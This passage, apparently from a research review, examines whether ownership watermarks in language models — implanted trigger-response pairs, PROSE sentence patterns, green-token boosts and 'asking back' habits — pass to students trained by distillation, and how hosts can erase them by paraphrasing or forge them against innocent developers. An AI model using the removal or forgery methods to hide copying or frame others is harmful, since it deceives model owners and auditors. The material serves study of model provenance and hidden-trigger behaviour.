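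Cloud and colleagues explained this by the teacher and student having the same starting weights. In simplified form, let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

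$$\Delta^{T} J^{T} J \Delta = \|J\Delta\|^{2} \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about, unless JΔ is zero. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step could just as well lead away from the trait.

A trigger-response pair might pass to a student in this way. For instance, Sentient built Dobby on an open Llama model, and a host could distil Dobby into a fresh copy of the same Llama. But a harmless watermark keeps ‖JΔ‖, which measures how much it changes the answers to the host's prompts, close to zero, and owners who use the null-space constraint aim for this. A trigger-response pair should also have no effect until someone sends the trigger, unlike a love of cats, which can influence everything the teacher writes.

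Later experiments give conflicting results on how much the starting weights matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia models (160 million parameters) to prefer certain animals. They trained students on numbers from these teachers and control students on numbers from unmodified models. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and by how much the animal's probability typically rose in those students. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students in this group.

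| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences can therefore pass between models with different starting weights, though far more weakly. In a second family, OLMo, the median rise was 2.1 points when the models shared initial weights but not training data, and 2.5 points when they shared neither. For a host assessing the risk, whether the student starts from the same trained model seems to matter much more than whether it shares only the random initial weights.

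The teacher's number frequencies alone carried part of the signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that kept only those frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and the OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Training on the teacher's full probabilities gave more consistent transfer with less training, and much of that transfer came from the probabilities of the animal names. An implanted response could pass to a student in the same way if the watermark raised its probability in every context, but this experiment did not test trigger-response pairs.

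Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in larger models. With Qwen2.5-7B, it depended on the width of the LoRA matrices and disappeared with full fine-tuning. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a model less than one-fortieth the size.

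*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that biases can also pass between model families through ordinary prose, citing an experiment with a dataset of concise answers. In such prose, the meaning of the text can carry the bias, and the models don't need to share weights.

### Fixed pairs and PROSE in the same test

Few researchers have distilled a model with an ownership watermark and then checked the student for the watermark. In the most direct test, Sun and colleagues marked copies of Qwen2.5-3B with PROSE and five other methods. They collected each copy's answers to 1,000 questions and fine-tuned a student on those answers with LoRA. Some of the questions came from the school mathematics set GSM8K and the rest from a general instruction set.

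The students inherited none of the fixed designs, whatever the mixture of questions. They matched none of the eight hedgehog triggers, ten Chain & Hash questions or 1,024 Perinucleus pairs. They also matched none of the 95 test conversations for *CTCC*, whose trigger is a contradiction between two messages.

PROSE, which marks the last sentence of mathematical answers, gave very different results. The table also includes the mathematical version of the green-token watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues trained into model weights. The table's last column gives the chance that an unmarked model would score as high, which must be below 0.001 for a pass.

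| Mathematics in the student's data | PROSE matches out of 100 | Green tokens, chance result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 57 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 78 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 82 | 0.41 |
| 40% | 89 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 92 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 93 | 0.01 |

At 5%, the student had seen only 50 mathematical answers, yet it matched 57 times, far above the threshold of 22. It never matched on 100 general questions. The result differs from that for fixed pairs because almost every mathematical answer from the marked teacher ends in one of the secret sentence patterns. A student that learns to solve problems from these answers also learns to end its own answers that way. The host doesn't need to know the owner's test questions, because any mathematical question triggers the mark.

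Still, this result comes from one teacher and one domain. Sun and colleagues don't name the student's starting model, so the result can't show whether the mark would pass between unrelated models. They also kept the total at 1,000 examples, so the effect could depend on either the number of marked answers or their share of the total. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoned training data in which the number mattered more. If the same is true here, 50 mathematical answers might be enough even in a much larger dataset.

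The student was also trained for fewer than 50 updates, since it made three passes over 1,000 examples in batches of at least 64. Longer training without the triggers should not help the student inherit fixed pairs, but it might help with green tokens, which leave only a faint trace in each answer, especially in mathematics.

Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, likewise call existing fingerprints "largely ineffective" for detecting distillation. Their test, for models that handle images and text, needs no implanted mark. It checks whether the alleged teacher assigns unusually high probability to the suspect's answers compared with reference models. This comparison helps rule out answers that any competent model would easily predict.

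### Watermarks added while the teacher writes

An owner who serves a model through an API can also mark its text without fine-tuning the model, such as by boosting green tokens during generation. Sander and colleagues reported in 2024 that students trained on such text inherit a weaker version of the pattern, an effect they called radioactivity. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a chance of a false match below 10⁻³⁰, even with test prompts that were not in the student's training data. These marks protect only against distillation, so an owner worried about stolen weights would still need a watermark implanted in the model.

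The usual boost raises every green token equally, including ones that fit the sentence badly. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead favour tokens that should do the most to make a future student write green tokens. The owner doesn't know which student a host will train, so a small open model stands in for it. Ideally, the owner would measure how much training the stand-in on each possible token would raise its probability of writing green ones. This is a product of two gradients, like the one that predicts how fine-tuning weakens a trigger-response pair. Computing it for the whole vocabulary would be too slow, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation:

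$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(g_t - L)$$

Here q_t is the stand-in's probability for token t, g_t is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability of green tokens. The owner multiplies Δ_t by a strength λ and adds the result to the token's score.

Suppose the teacher and the stand-in both give a red word a probability of 99% and a green word 1%. With λ at 140 and a temperature of 1, the new method raises the green word's probability to 14%. An ordinary boost of 6 would raise it to 80%, and the teacher would usually write the wrong word. The new method therefore puts more of its signal where the model has several plausible choices.

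Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek solve 7,473 GSM8K problems, then fine-tuned students on the solutions with LoRA. Half the vocabulary is green. To check a student, the owner gives it many pieces of new text from the teacher and measures the share of green tokens it writes next. Hoeffding's inequality again limits the chance that an unrelated model reaches a given share. With 10,000 pieces of text, the limit is 0.14 for a green share of 51%, which is weak evidence, and 0.0003 for 52%.

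The hardest test used a Llama student with a Qwen stand-in, and the owner could see only the student's text. At a cut-off that flagged none of the 100 students of an unmarked teacher, the new method detected 55% of marked students and the ordinary boost detected 24%. With no false positives among 100 students, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same calculation that Sun and colleagues used for PROSE.

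The settings that achieved this detection rate made the teacher much less accurate. It solved 67% of the problems with the new method and 66% with the ordinary boost, compared with around 80% at milder settings of both. Xu and colleagues expect companies to mark only the answers to requests that look like distillation, so that most customers are unaffected. But a host who mixes those answers with unmarked text weakens the signal. In their tests, both methods became less detectable as the marked share fell, and the new method lost its advantage when that share was very small.

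### Teaching the student to ask back

A conversational habit can also serve as a watermark. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) use a system prompt to instruct the teacher to end its answers with a follow-up question about what the user is trying to do. The prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, but an owner could presumably fine-tune the same habit into a model.

The teacher was Llama 3.3 70B. Yang and colleagues trained 63 students from three other model families on its answers to about 3,000 prompts, then tested each student on 561 new prompts without the system prompt. Another model judged whether each answer asked the user a question in return. For the students in the last row of the table, the researchers paraphrased the training prompts before the teacher answered them.

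| Teacher's instructions | Teacher | Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Ask back every time | 91% | 81% | 74% | 41% |
| Ask back for a fifth of prompts | 18% | 16% | 32% | 16% |
| Ask back every time, prompts paraphrased | 60% | 48% | 55% | 18% |

When the teacher asked back every time, the students picked up 88.9%, 80.9% and 45.2% of the habit in relative terms. The students came from different developers and had different starting weights from the teacher, so this is stronger evidence of transfer between unrelated models than the PROSE test. In a subtler version, the teacher remarked on the user's goal in a fifth of its answers. Its students did so in 7% to 12% of theirs, compared with less than 2% for unmarked students.

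Asking follow-up questions is much weaker evidence of copying than a secret pattern, because many chatbots do it anyway. Yang and colleagues used base models as students so that existing assistant habits would not confuse the results. In a real dispute, the suspect model will probably have had other conversational training, and its developer could reasonably say that the habit came from there. The owner would need to compare the suspect model with many independent chatbots, not just base models.

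Users seem to tolerate at least the low-frequency versions. In a 20-person study, average ratings for marked and unmarked assistants differed by at most 0.2 points on a five-point scale. That sample is too small to rule out a mild annoyance that would matter to a company with millions of customers.

### Rewriting the answers before training

A host who suspects a watermark can paraphrase the teacher's answers before training a student on them. This takes less work than paraphrasing everything a stolen model writes, because the host paraphrases each training example once and can then run the student normally. According to *DITTO* (2025), Pan and colleagues showed that paraphrasing can largely erase inherited text watermarks.

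The newer methods lack a comparable test. Xu and colleagues report none for Antidistillation Fingerprinting, but rewriting would probably destroy much of its signal, because whether a token is green depends on the exact two tokens before it. *Asking Back* paraphrased the host's questions but not the teacher's answers. Yang and colleagues leave rewritten answers to future work, but a host could delete the closing question.

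PROSE may survive rewriting better, since its patterns depend on the structure of a sentence's meaning. Sun and colleagues did not rewrite the answers in their distillation test, but when they translated the mathematical answers of three marked models into French and back, 79 to 90 out of 100 still matched the pattern. Most of the endings in a student's training data would therefore still be marked after such a translation. A host who noticed the pattern could remove the last sentence or ask for a different kind.

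An attacker can also use inherited watermarks to forge evidence. *DITTO* describes an attacker who trains a student on a victim's watermarked text, measures how this changes the student's token scores, and adds the difference to another model's scores. That model's text then carries the victim's watermark. If an innocent developer trained on enough of this text, a watermark test could wrongly identify their model as a distilled copy of the victim's.
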